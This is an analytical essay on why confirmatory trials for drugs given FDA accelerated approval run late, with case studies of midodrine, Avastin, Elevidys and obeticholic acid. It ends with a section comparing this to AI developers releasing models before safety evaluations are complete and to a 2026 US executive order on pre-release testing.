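Suppose a drug does $30 million of net harm a year, and withdrawing it would cost $150 million in interrupted treatment, extra doctors' visits and losses to the sponsor. If patients would otherwise use the drug for ten more years, withdrawal prevents $300 million of harm and is worth the cost. If only four years of use remain, it prevents $120 million, so the regulator leaves the drug on the market, even though it would not have approved the drug had it known about the harm. A sponsor therefore gains some protection by finishing its safety study late, because the harm left to prevent shrinks each year and the cost of withdrawal grows if more patients come to depend on the drug.

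A company may also raise k on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began to integrate the two companies' systems, making a later break-up more costly. The nearest equivalent for a drug sponsor is promoting its drug heavily before the trial results are available, though sponsors have many other reasons to promote their drugs.

The model also applies to the original approval. A regulator can sensibly allow an activity that it expects to do slight harm, in order to learn more about its effects, if it can easily stop the activity later. If stopping it would be difficult, the regulator should refuse at the start. However, a company that fears a reversal may never launch a product that would probably have been useful, so in some cases the regulator does better to promise leniency.

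In this model, everyone learns θ once the activity is under way, whereas nobody learns it from an unfinished study. The model in *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) is closer to the problem because evidence about a product builds up gradually both before and after launch. The ideal regulator approves the product once it is confident enough that the product is good, and withdraws it only if that confidence falls to a second, lower level. Keeping a doubtful product on sale for a while is reasonable because the regulator is still learning about it.

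How long it should wait depends on whether the evidence is really coming. Suppose a drug is worth $100 million a year if it works and does $100 million of harm if it doesn't, it has ten years of use ahead, and the regulator now puts the chance that it works at 45%. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If a trial will settle the question after one year, keeping the drug until then is worth

−10 + 0.45 × 9 × 100 = $395 million

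because the regulator will keep a good drug for nine more years and remove a bad one. If no trial will ever report, keeping the drug for ten years loses $100 million. So the regulator should wait for a trial that will finish and remove the drug if the trial won't. A sponsor whose trial is half full can always say that the result is nearly there, and the FDA may find this hard to disprove.

Henry and colleagues also recommend lenient standards for approval and withdrawal, and no liability, when a good product brings large benefits that its maker cannot capture, as many drugs do. Stricter standards or liability would lead companies to test too few such products. When those wider benefits are small, liability usefully discourages companies from spending too much on poor prospects. They describe liability as rare for medicines, which is hard to reconcile with Merck's $4.85 billion settlement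 over Vioxx. Their case for lenient withdrawal standards also depends on evidence continuing to arrive after launch whatever the company does. Reports of side effects do arrive that way, but proof of benefit usually requires the sponsor's trial.

### Midodrine

The FDA's main attempt to remove a drug over inadequate follow-up studies involved midodrine (ProAmatine), which treats orthostatic hypotension, a condition that can make people faint when they stand up. The FDA approved the drug in 1996 because it raised blood pressure, but still needed proof that patients felt better. Shire, which acquired the drug in 1999, submitted trial results in 2005, but the FDA thought they showed too little benefit.

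In August 2007, the FDA warned the manufacturers that midodrine would be "subject to withdrawal" if it did not receive acceptable studies in a timely manner. This was unusual enough for FDA Law Blog to headline its 2007 post *Is FDA Poised to Withdraw the First Subpart H Approval?* (Subpart H is the regulation behind accelerated approval). The FDA did not act for three years. On 16 August 2010, it proposed to withdraw every version of the drug because the required studies had not been completed with due diligence (Karst, 2010, *FDA Issues NOOH Proposing to Withdraw All Midodrine HCl Approvals*).

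Doctors protested at once. The Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart specialists, wrote on 24 August that about 100,000 patients took midodrine and that the FDA had identified no problem with its safety or effectiveness, according to Cardiovascular Business' *HRS, FDA express views over proposed midodrine withdrawal*. In a letter carried by the American Society of Nephrology, organisations with about 60,000 members conceded that clinical data were not available and relied on their members' collective experience. Dr. Wes (2010), in *Midodrine's Updates*, a physician's blog, describes flooded phone lines and puts the number of alternative treatments at "exactly... none".

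The FDA replied that it had only proposed withdrawing the drug and that patients would keep access to it while the agency obtained the data. On 10 September, 25 days after the proposal, the FDA announced that it would work with Shire, the generic manufacturers and others to decide what evidence was needed.

The FDA had threatened a company with almost nothing to lose. Five generic manufacturers had entered the market in 2003, and Shire said it no longer made any profit from midodrine. Two days after the FDA's proposal, Shire confirmed that it would stop making the drug. In the earlier inequality, V was close to zero for Shire, so even a certain withdrawal would have cost it little. Patients would have borne the loss, along with generic companies that were not required to do a study.

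Shire then changed course and asked the FDA for final approval, acceptance of its plan for new trials, or the public hearing required before a withdrawal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drug in limbo, Catch-22 for FDA* (2011) explained that approving midodrine on the old trials would invite the next manufacturer to ask for the same treatment, while a hearing would let doctors and companies present 15 years of patients' experience. The FDA did not want the hearing, according to the Inquirer's *How a little-known drug posed a big FDA dilemma* (2011). In December 2011, the FDA and Shire agreed that the company would run two more trials by the end of 2014, a timetable that Shire said matched its original request.

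The trials were to cost $15 million to $20 million, and Shire would have to buy the tablets from its generic competitors. Shire had other products to bring before the FDA and may have agreed to pay because it wanted the agency's goodwill, since profit from midodrine cannot explain the decision. This suggests that reputation influences some sponsors more than Sarepta's record implies.

Both trials avoided the recruitment problem by enrolling people who already took midodrine and replacing it with a placebo only briefly. *Clinical benefit of midodrine hydrochloride in symptomatic orthostatic hypotension* (Smith, Wan and colleagues, 2016) tested 19 patients on a tilting table. They felt faint after an average of 27 minutes upright on midodrine and 18 minutes on placebo. The gain was statistically significant, but could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 15 minutes. *A Phase 4, Randomized-withdrawal,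 Double-blind, Placebo controlled, Parallel-group Study* (EU Clinical Trials Register, 2015) randomised 67 patients. Thirty per cent of those on midodrine lost their response to treatment, compared with 44% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.31).

Midodrine probably helps, at least for a few hours after a dose. The FDA has neither converted the approval nor withdrawn it. Twenty-nine years after going on sale, the drug is still on FDA's *Ongoing*, a list of unconverted approvals outside cancer and infectious disease that includes decisions up to November 2025. Droxidopa, approved in 2014 for a similar condition, is also on the list. Its confirmatory trial was originally due in August 2021.

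### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

The FDA did remove a use that patients defended, once the agency had results from finished trials. In 2008, it granted accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer because the drug appeared to delay tumour growth. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count four later trials that failed to confirm the benefit. In December 2010, the agency said it would withdraw approval for that use, and the manufacturer, Roche's subsidiary Genentech, appealed.

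The June 2011 hearing lasted two days and often resembled a courtroom trial, with testimony and cross-examination (Associated Press, 2011). About 30 women with breast cancer spoke, many in tears, and said that Avastin had given them years of life, according to Drug Topics. Terry Kalley, whose wife took the drug, had founded a group to lobby the FDA and said it took no money from Roche. He called the hearing a "death trial" of the women who relied on Avastin.

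Some patients and doctors asked whether a few women might be "super-responders" whose benefit did not show in the average results. This is possible, but nobody could identify such women in advance, and a woman who does well on a drug might have done as well without it. The advisory panel voted unanimously that the trials had not verified a benefit and that the approval should not continue while Genentech ran more trials. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked Avastin's breast cancer approval on 18 November 2011. Her decision ran to 69 pages, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*.

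Withdrawing Avastin's breast cancer approval was also easier than most withdrawals, because the drug stayed on sale for colon, lung, kidney and brain cancers, and doctors could still prescribe it off-label for breast cancer. Genentech lost an approved use, but patients did not face losing the drug entirely, as midodrine's patients had. Even so, the process took 11 months from the FDA's proposal. In the earlier example, 11 months of sales would be worth about $180 million, three times the cost of the trial.

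### Elevidys

Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is given once and costs $3.2 million. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 for young boys who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Families argued that improvements on secondary measures, such as the time it takes to stand up, mattered to them. In June 2024, the FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval for patients who could walk and added an accelerated approval for those who could not. The FDA widened the drug's market after a finished trial missed its main goal, so r can be very low.

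In March and June 2025, Sarepta reported that two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and it stopped supplying the therapy to such patients. A third patient died in a trial of a related Sarepta product for another disease. After news of that death, the FDA asked the company on 18 July to stop all shipments of the therapy. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. Parents campaigned to have access restored. On 28 July, the FDA said shipments could resume for patients who can walk, after concluding that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy. Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible, left the agency the next day amid criticism of its handling of the case, and returned in August.

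In November 2025, the FDA removed the approval for patients who cannot walk, added a boxed warning about liver failure and told Sarepta to study liver injury in about 200 more patients. Patients who can walk could still get the therapy when Kaltenboeck and colleagues wrote about it in April 2026. They criticise the FDA's abrupt request to halt shipments, which bypassed its usual withdrawal procedure and gave families no chance to prepare.

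Two identifiable deaths after Elevidys treatment, and a third involving a related product, prompted more action from the agency in a few months than years of doubt about the drug's benefit had. Both patients who died after receiving Elevidys were teenagers with liver failure, and they belonged to the group that has since lost access, so returning the drug to other patients is defensible. But nearly 1,000 patients had received Elevidys, and doctors still could not tell families how much benefit to expect in exchange for the risk.

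### The agency's reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues, most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010), that the FDA's authority depends less on its formal powers than on what doctors, companies, patients and politicians believe about its competence. Companies obey an agency that they expect others to trust. The FDA therefore guards its reputation, which a withdrawal can damage by suggesting that the approval was a mistake. Silverman (2011), introducing an interview with Carpenter, called the Avastin hearing "a referendum of sorts" in which more was at stake than one drug.

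This account allows for some withdrawals, because an agency that keeps a discredited drug on sale can also lose trust. The FDA's response depends on which audience it is more afraid of disappointing. The doctors and patients who wanted midodrine were united, and nobody could identify anyone it had harmed. In the Avastin case, the cancer specialists on the panel had seen the failed trials and wanted the use withdrawn. The people Kaltenboeck's team interviewed often cited that decision as an example of accelerated approval working as intended, so the withdrawal may have helped the FDA's reputation in the long run.

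Accelerated approval should in principle make withdrawal less embarrassing, because the FDA says from the start that the benefit is unproven. Regulators probably understand this better than patients, many of whom take approval to mean that a drug works.

### What other sponsors learn

Each overdue study that the FDA tolerates gives other sponsors a reason to lower their estimate of q. Suppose the sponsor of the stronger drug in the earlier table, where a failed trial leads to withdrawal half the time, knows of ten overdue studies, three of which ended in withdrawal. It puts q at 30%, and it has a financial reason to complete its trial if q is at least 18%, so it would finish. If the FDA then tolerates seven more overdue studies, the record becomes three in 17, or just under 18%, and the sponsor no longer has that reason, even though its drug has not changed.

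This also changes the regulator's calculation. Removing the drug in the earlier example costs its patients an expected $55 million a year. But each other sponsor that finishes a trial in response lets the FDA remove its drug if it proves harmful, which saves an expected 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million a year. If one withdrawal persuaded four similar sponsors to finish their trials, the expected savings would exceed the cost. However, an official deciding about a single drug hears from that drug's patients, while the people who would benefit from the other four trials don't know that the decision affects them.

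Some sponsors will expect their own case to differ from the record. A company whose drug treats a fatal disease and has no competitor can expect more protest on its behalf, and so a lower q, than one whose drug has several substitutes.

### Withdrawals since 2021

The FDA has become less lenient. Half of the withdrawals that the HHS OIG counted had occurred since January 2021, and for cancer uses, Kaltenboeck and colleagues report six withdrawals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. The increase began with a review of cancer approvals whose trials had failed. That review was under way before the FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, so the controversy over that drug cannot have started it.

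The increase may not have lasted. By May 2024, the FDA had withdrawn 41 of 315 accelerated approvals (13.0%), according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). Two years earlier, the inspectors' figure was 13% of 278, or about 36. In Troutman Pepper's count, nine of the 68 approvals for infectious diseases had ended in withdrawal, compared with only four of the 53 for blood, nerve and other disorders outside cancer and infection, the group that includes midodrine and the Duchenne drugs.

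Most of these withdrawals were voluntary. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* gives the example of Bayer, which in March 2024 gave up its lymphoma drug Aliqopa after the confirmatory trial failed, and waived its right to a hearing. The FDA still influences voluntary withdrawals, since companies usually act after the agency asks, and a company that expects to lose an appeal may prefer to avoid one. Some companies also had little to lose, such as Bristol Myers Squibb, which gave up a small-cell lung cancer use of Opdivo, a drug with many other approved uses.

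Only three sponsors have made the FDA go through an appeal to remove a drug. The first appeal concerned Avastin, and the second concerned Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, which took 30 months to remove and left the market in 2023. The 2022 law shortened the procedure, and the FDA then withdrew the myeloma drug Pepaxto within seven months of proposing to do so. Pepaxto is a weak test of the new procedure because its manufacturer had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so no patients stood to lose it.

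All three contested cases followed a finished trial with a bad result. They raise r, the chance that a failed trial ends in withdrawal, but provide much less evidence about q, the chance that an unfinished trial does. If r rises while q stays low, a sponsor has even more reason to leave its trial unfinished. There are some signs that q has risen too. In January 2022, Gilead withdrew two uses of its cancer drug Zydelig after struggling to recruit for the confirmatory trial. At about the same time, Secura Bio withdrew the myeloma drug Farydak because it could not feasibly complete the required studies. But both companies acted voluntarily, and the FDA has yet to show that it can remove a widely used drug over its sponsor's objection simply because the evidence is late.

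### Approvals that expire

Since November 2014, Japan has been able to grant regenerative products, which include cell and gene therapies, a conditional approval for up to seven years. Jokura, Yano and Yamato (2017), in *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval*, explain that the company must apply for ordinary approval with data from every patient treated in that period. If it doesn't, the approval lapses by default, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the product failed or that the company neglected the work. Missing results therefore count against the sponsor in much the same way as bad ones.

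The first such product was HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, made by Terumo. Japan approved it for five years in September 2015, after an uncontrolled study of seven patients. Terumo was to compare 60 treated patients with 120 others, but recruitment was slow, and the health ministry gave it three more years. In July 2024, the ministry's advisers concluded that the data did not show that HeartSheet worked, and the product left the market. Collategene, AnGes's gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received a five-year approval in 2019. AnGes withdrew its application for ordinary approval in June 2024 because later data did not reproduce the earlier results.

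The first two products to reach the end of their terms both left the market, and in both cases the company had collected the data. This is encouraging, but two products are too few to prove that expiry caused the companies to finish their studies, and neither product had a patient following like midodrine's. HeartSheet also stayed available for almost nine years on evidence from seven patients, while public insurance helped pay for it.

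An expiry date works only if the regulator is willing to let the approval lapse. In the European Union, conditional approvals last one year and the regulator can renew them annually. Yet when Salcher-Konrad and colleagues followed 21 uses of cancer drugs for a median of about seven years, they found delays in 61% of the European study obligations, compared with 40% of the American ones. The sample is small, and the two regulators often asked for different studies. Still, if a regulator renews an approval every year whatever the sponsor has done, companies will treat it as permanent.

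### When restraint is right

Some drugs help patients even though their trials fail or run late. Pfizer withdrew Mylotarg, a leukaemia drug with accelerated approval, in 2010 after its confirmatory trial found no benefit and more early deaths. Other researchers then tested smaller, divided doses, and the FDA approved the drug again in 2017. For seven years, most American patients could not get a drug that would have helped some of them. The withdrawal was reasonable on the evidence available in 2010, but the case shows that a failed trial can lead to the withdrawal of a useful drug when the problem is the dosing.

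After a large trial failed to show that the lung cancer drug gefitinib (Iressa) prolonged survival, the FDA kept the drug approved but in 2005 limited it to patients who were already benefiting or had benefited from it. Researchers had by then found that gefitinib works mainly in tumours with a particular mutation, and in 2015 the agency approved it for patients whose tumours have it.

Limiting a drug to its current patients could also serve as a penalty for an unfinished study. It spares the people who rely on the drug, who are most likely to protest, but the sponsor loses the new patients on whom most of its future sales depend. That loss can be nearly as costly to the sponsor as withdrawal, and the FDA would find the threat easier to carry out. The limit would still be hard on newly diagnosed patients with no other treatment, and it would amount to withdrawal for a therapy given only once,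 such as Elevidys, because every patient is a new one.

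## How the causes combine in one drug, and how much each explains

Intercept Pharmaceuticals sold the liver drug obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) in the United States from May 2016 to September 2025 without ever confirming that it helped patients live longer or avoid a liver transplant. The company had started its confirmatory trial, COBALT, 17 months before approval, as the FDA now wants sponsors to do, but the drug stayed on sale for almost four years after the trial's last patient visit.

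### A broad approval

Obeticholic acid treats primary biliary cholangitis, a rare disease in which the immune system slowly destroys the small bile ducts in the liver. About 130,000 Americans have it, most of them women, and it can lead to cirrhosis (severe liver scarring), a transplant or death. About 40% of patients respond poorly to the standard drug, ursodeoxycholic acid, and in 2016 they had no other approved treatment.

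The FDA granted obeticholic acid accelerated approval based on a one-year trial with 216 patients. The surrogate endpoint combined two blood tests, one for bilirubin and one for alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises when bile does not drain properly. Nearly half of the patients on the drug met the endpoint, compared with 10% of those on placebo. About 92% of the patients had early-stage disease, according to the FDA's (2024) briefing for its outside advisers, but the agency approved the drug for every stage. It reasoned that the disease was rare, that these patients had no alternative and that treatment at any stage might help.

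The FDA's broad approval made COBALT harder to run. Intercept had designed the trial for sicker patients, who were likely to need a transplant or die sooner, but from May 2016 their doctors could prescribe the drug outside the trial. If the FDA had approved it only for early-stage disease, the trial would have remained the main way for sicker patients to get it. At this stage, the cause was access outside the trial. The trial was already running, so there is no sign yet of weak leverage or fear of the result.

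### Patients who switched or stopped

COBALT compared obeticholic acid with placebo, and most patients in both groups also took the standard drug. Its main measure was the time until a patient died, had a transplant or showed one of several signs of liver failure. According to the published account, *COBALT* (Kowdley, Hirschfield and colleagues, 2024), the plan called for 428 patients and 127 such events. Intercept paid for the study, and several of the authors worked for the company.

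The investigators relaxed the entry criteria but had enrolled only 334 patients when recruitment ended in December 2020. The FDA counted 116 participating hospitals in 27 countries, which means each enrolled an average of fewer than three patients in six years. Intercept had also told the FDA in August 2019 that 51% of patients had discontinued.

By the end, 26 of the 166 placebo patients (16%) had started commercial obeticholic acid, compared with 13 of the 168 patients in the drug group (8%). Doctors had a good idea of who was on placebo because they routinely measure alkaline phosphatase in this disease and could see it was not falling. Another 21 placebo patients started fibrates, older cholesterol drugs that doctors prescribe off-label for the disease, and seven started the standard drug. The approval of obeticholic acid therefore accounts for only about half of the outside treatment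 that placebo patients started.

Crossover to the commercial drug also did less damage to the result than one might expect. Suppose the drug really cut the risk of an event by 40%, as Intercept assumed when it planned the trial. Suppose too that the 16% of placebo patients who switched did so on the first day and benefited fully. Relative to an untreated group, the placebo group's risk would be

0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.94

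The drug group's risk would then be 0.6/0.94, or 0.64 times that of the placebo group. The trial would still show a 36% reduction.

Patients who stopped taking obeticholic acid probably did more damage. The drug group took it for an average of 29.5 of the 40.3 months of follow-up, or 73% of the time. If the drug protects patients only while they take it, the group's risk would be

0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 1 = 0.71

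and the ratio between the groups would be 0.76. Side effects were the most common reason for stopping, and severe itching affected 30% of patients on the drug. Itching would have driven people out of the trial even if no pharmacy had stocked the drug.

### Two warnings and a forecast of failure

In February 2018, the FDA added a boxed warning after deaths and liver failure among patients with advanced cirrhosis, most of whom had received too high a dose. The warning concerned dosing and did not exclude anyone from COBALT. The agency then found 25 cases of serious liver injury in patients with cirrhosis who had taken the recommended dose. In May 2021, it ruled out the drug for patients with more advanced cirrhosis, including 185 of the 334 in COBALT (55%). Those 185 patients had to stop taking the study drug, although the investigators continued to follow them.

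This restriction came too late to explain the trial's main problems. An independent committee had reviewed the unblinded results in September 2020 and told Intercept that December that COBALT was unlikely to show a benefit in the enrolled patients "as an aggregate or in any subpopulation". The company then stopped enrolment. The last visit took place in December 2021, so patients lost at most about seven months of treatment because of the restriction.

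Kowdley and colleagues say instead that the trial ended early because a long placebo-controlled trial was impossible once patients could buy treatment. In the commentary *Challenges of Full FDA Approval for Obeticholic Acid*, the Stanford liver specialist Kwo (2025) also blames the number of placebo patients who left. The forecast of failure is the better-documented reason because the FDA quotes the committee's minutes, although crossover may have contributed to that forecast.

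After the committee's advice, Intercept proposed giving everyone in the trial the drug openly and comparing them with patients outside it. The FDA insisted on keeping the placebo group, but let the company add milder events to the main measure so that the trial could reach its target of 127 events. By then the company knew that the trial would probably fail, so fear of the result could have influenced the proposal. But the proposal is weak evidence of that, because Intercept had already planned a comparison with outside patients in October 2014, before it enrolled anyone.

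### What COBALT found

The results are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. A ratio below 1 favours obeticholic acid, and one above 1 favours placebo.

| Outcome | Events, drug vs placebo | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original main measure | 48 vs 48 | 1.01 | 0.68–1.51 |
| Expanded main measure | 151 in total | 0.84 | 0.61–1.16 |
| Death or transplant, all patients | 34 vs 29 | 1.18 | 0.72–1.93 |
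| Death or transplant, patients still eligible after May 2021 | 11 vs 2 | 4.77 | 1.03–22.09 |

Intercept argued that the COBALT trial was too weak to interpret. The FDA answered that the trial had 151 events, more than the 127 in the company's plan. But that plan assumed a 40% reduction in risk across the whole drug group, including people who stopped taking the drug. If the true ratio was 0.76, as in the calculation above, a trial with 151 events would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, so Intercept was right that COBALT could have missed a real effect.

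The company also argued that the comparison was biased because the placebo patients with the worst blood tests were most likely to leave. When Kowdley and colleagues adjusted for this, the hazard ratio for the original measure fell to between 0.77 and 0.82, but the result was still consistent with no benefit. The FDA pointed out that average follow-up was almost identical in the two groups, at about 40 months. It had also counted events after patients stopped or switched treatment, as Intercept's analysis plan specified.

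The deaths and transplants are harder for Intercept to explain, because crossover does not normally make a helpful drug look harmful. Mehta (2024) warned in *FDA Introductory Remarks*, part of the agency's presentation to its advisers, that crossover could have hidden some of the harm. One of the two placebo-group events in the last row was a transplant in a patient who had switched to commercial obeticholic acid and taken it for about two years.

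With only thirteen events, however, the true ratio could be close to 1. Among the sicker patients, for whom the FDA had ruled out the drug in 2021, deaths and transplants were about equally common in the two groups (23 of 87 on the drug and 27 of 98 on placebo). The trial gives reason to worry about harm but does not measure it precisely.

### The sponsor's other evidence

Intercept's best figures came from non-randomised comparisons. Kowdley and colleagues compared COBALT's drug group with 1,051 untreated people from a US insurance database, weighted to resemble the trial's patients, and found a hazard ratio of 0.39. In a second study, which used only the database, the hazard ratio was 0.37 for 403 treated patients compared with 4,174 untreated ones.

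Both analyses excluded events that occurred more than 90 days after a treated patient stopped taking the drug. If patients stop because they are getting worse, this rule removes some of the worst outcomes from the treated group. In COBALT, 31 of the 48 patients in the drug group who had an event had already stopped taking the drug, typically about nine months earlier. The same 168 treated patients had 48 events in the randomised comparison but only 17 in the comparison with patients outside the trial. The 90-day rule doesn't explain all of that drop, because the database also lacked the data for a liver score that counted as an event in the trial.

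In the second study, the rate among treated patients rose from 1.7 to 4.4 events per 100 patients per year after they stopped taking the drug. The drug may have been protecting them, or the patients who stopped may have been sicker, and the FDA concluded that it could not tell which from the data. When its reviewers counted every death and transplant regardless of treatment, the ratio was 0.80, with a range of 0.45 to 1.38.

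In December 2021, the company told the FDA that it expected to reach the required number of events with the expanded measure, but in its later application it called the trial underpowered. This change may reflect unwillingness to accept a bad result, but a company that sincerely believed crossover had ruined its trial might have argued the same way.

### From the last visit to withdrawal

Obeticholic acid was on sale in the United States for about 112 months. The COBALT trial was still enrolling patients for the first 54 of those months and followed them for another 13. The remaining 45 months came after the last patient visit, when neither recruitment nor crossover could cause further delay.

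Intercept was still discussing the contents of its application with the FDA in November 2023, nearly two years after the trial ended. It spent part of that time on the second database study, although the FDA had told it in January 2022 that such data could only support its case and that the decision would rest mainly on the randomised trial. Whatever its reasons, Intercept kept its sales while it prepared the application, and this period is the part of the record that best fits financial gain as an explanation for delay.

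In September 2024, the FDA asked its advisers whether the evidence confirmed a benefit for patients who could still take the drug, and whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks for those patients. The advisers answered no to both questions, voting 10 to 1 on the second. In November, the FDA refused to convert the drug's accelerated approval to full approval. This kind of refusal does not cancel an accelerated approval, so the drug stayed on sale for ten more months. Intercept then withdrew it at the FDA's request, according to *Optimizing Care in Primary Biliary Cholangitis*, a review of treatments for the disease.

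In those ten months, the main cause was the regulator's reluctance to remove a drug in use, although the usual justification for that reluctance had weakened. In June and August 2024, the FDA had granted accelerated approval to two other drugs for the same patients, elafibranor and seladelpar. *Obeticholic Acid and Other Farnesoid-X-Receptor (FXR) Agonists* reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had recommended revoking its own approval that June, mostly because of COBALT. The drug remained approved in the United Kingdom even after the US withdrawal. A sponsor's risk of losing its market after a failed trial therefore depends on the regulator as well as the evidence.

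Elafibranor and seladelpar won approval based on the same kind of blood tests, so their sponsors also have to show that patients do better. Kwo expects their trials to meet the same difficulties, because doctors may not want to leave patients with advanced disease on placebo. Those patients now have more drugs to switch to than patients in COBALT did.

### Rival explanations

A slow disease can delay a trial even if the sponsor is diligent and nobody can get the drug elsewhere. Intercept expected only 40% of COBALT's placebo patients to have an event within eight years. Early trials of the standard drug had the same problem, and researchers did not show that it improved survival until after its approval. Slow progression probably explains more of COBALT's length than any of the four causes, but it does not explain why the drug stayed on sale after the trial ended.

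Treatment can also change while a trial is running. In COBALT, nearly as many placebo patients started fibrates as started commercial obeticholic acid. New drugs for multiple sclerosis probably slowed the fingolimod trial in a similar way. Either an approval or other companies' products can cause such a change, and the sponsor controls neither.

The pandemic explains little about COBALT. Only three patients left the trial because of COVID-19, and the sponsor had already reported the high dropout rate in August 2019. The pandemic may, however, have slowed the final months of enrolment. Long trials were common well before 2020. FDLI's *The Accelerated Approval Program* cites a study of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2010. Among the confirmatory trials that showed a benefit, more than 40% took over five years to lead to full approval.

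A change of ownership can interrupt a study if the new owner has to replace staff or review the plan. Alfasigma bought Intercept in late 2023, after COBALT's enrolment had ended, so the sale could have affected the application but not enrolment. In other cases a new owner inherited the obligation, as Shire did when it acquired midodrine three years after approval. Even then, the sale may be a result of the problem rather than a cause, since companies have reason to sell products with poor prospects.

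Lack of money is a serious obstacle for some small companies, particularly those with only one product. But Novartis and Merck were late with studies or results too, and neither was short of cash. Funding also depends partly on incentives, because investors are more willing to pay for a trial if the company will lose its market without one.

### Comparing late trials across drugs

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) found that 54 of 100 trials for drugs approved between 2012 and July 2021 were late by the FDA's deadlines. The FDA's figure of 17% for 2024 is lower partly because it leaves out finished trials.

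Trials outside cancer were late 93% of the time, compared with 46% for cancer. These figures imply that only about one in six of the trials were outside cancer, so the 93% rests on a small number. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and several causes could produce it:

- Leverage may be greater in cancer, where the FDA has overseen far more withdrawals.
- Cancer sponsors can often run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, which makes recruitment easier and success more valuable.
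- Many cancers progress quickly, so a trial reaches its result sooner.

Fear of bad results is a less obvious explanation, unless drugs outside cancer are more likely to fail. The comparison shows where delays are concentrated, but not how much each of these causes contributes to them.

Comparing regulators that deal with the same drug removes some of these differences. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues found more delays in European obligations for cancer drugs than in American ones (61% against 40%). Europe's yearly renewals of conditional approvals could explain the gap. Differences in the drug's prospects or the sponsor's finances cannot easily explain it, because the drug, the disease and usually the company were the same.

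Differences between the studies could also explain the gap. If the European regulator asked for harder studies or set shorter deadlines, more of them would be late even if sponsors faced equal pressure from both regulators. Sometimes a single trial satisfies both regulators, so pressure from one can speed up the work owed to the other. At least 40% of studies were behind under each regulator, which suggests that a good part of the delay comes from causes common to both. The European regulator acted sooner on obeticholic acid, so it may not always be the more lenient.

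### Separating leverage from access

Trials that start before approval tend to lead to a decision sooner, as Tibau and colleagues found for conversions to traditional approval. An early start gives the FDA more leverage, but it also lets patients join before they can get the drug by prescription. Studies that sort drugs only by when the trial began, such as Shahzad, Naci and Wagner's *Association between preapproval confirmatory trial initiation and conversion to traditional approval*, therefore cannot separate the effect of leverage from that of access. The 2022 law will not help separate them, because it also changes both at once.

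The cleanest test of leverage would be an experiment in which the FDA put an expiry date on some accelerated approvals, chosen by lottery, and left the others open-ended. Patients could get the drugs by prescription in both groups, so a difference in trial completion would come from the threat of removal. If expiry dates cut the share of late trials from 54% to 34%, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 90 approvals in each group. The FDA has recently granted roughly 15 accelerated approvals a year, so reaching that number would take about 12 years.

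A faster method would compare countries within a single trial, since many trials run in several. Suppose a trial enrols ten patients a month in the United States and ten in countries where the drug is not yet on sale. After US approval, enrolment falls to four a month in the United States and eight elsewhere. The sponsor's incentive to finish has changed for the whole trial, because patients from every country count towards the result, but access has changed only in the United States. The fall of two a month elsewhere is therefore an estimate of the effect of weaker incentives, and the additional fall of four in the United States is an estimate of the effect of access.

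The sponsor could distort this comparison by moving effort to countries where recruiting is easier. Researchers would also need to know how many hospitals were active in each country, how much the sponsor paid them and which competing treatments patients could get. COBALT would be an imperfect test because the United States and the European Union both approved obeticholic acid in 2016, leaving fewer countries to compare. But sponsors already send the FDA regular progress reports on their confirmatory trials. If the agency asked for monthly enrolment by hospital and published the figures, researchers could make this comparison across dozens of drugs without waiting for the trials to finish.

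## Revenue, leverage and bad findings after an AI model is released

An AI developer can also start earning money from a model before it has finished checking that the model is safe. The unfinished work is usually an evaluation, in which testers look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, or a published report on such evaluations, called a model card or system card. The law requires some of this work, but for much of it, developers have only made promises to governments or the public.

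### Who decides on release

US developers don't formally need government approval to release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the Commerce Department test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes licensing.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, built on this arrangement. It requires officials to develop classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Axios'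 *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, secured the 30-day window and kept the framework voluntary, although others wanted it mandatory.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reads this as rejecting "an FDA for AI", but argues that the same section creates the framework for one.

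Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. By October the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could see its terms. Conner had given his evidence in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed in July.

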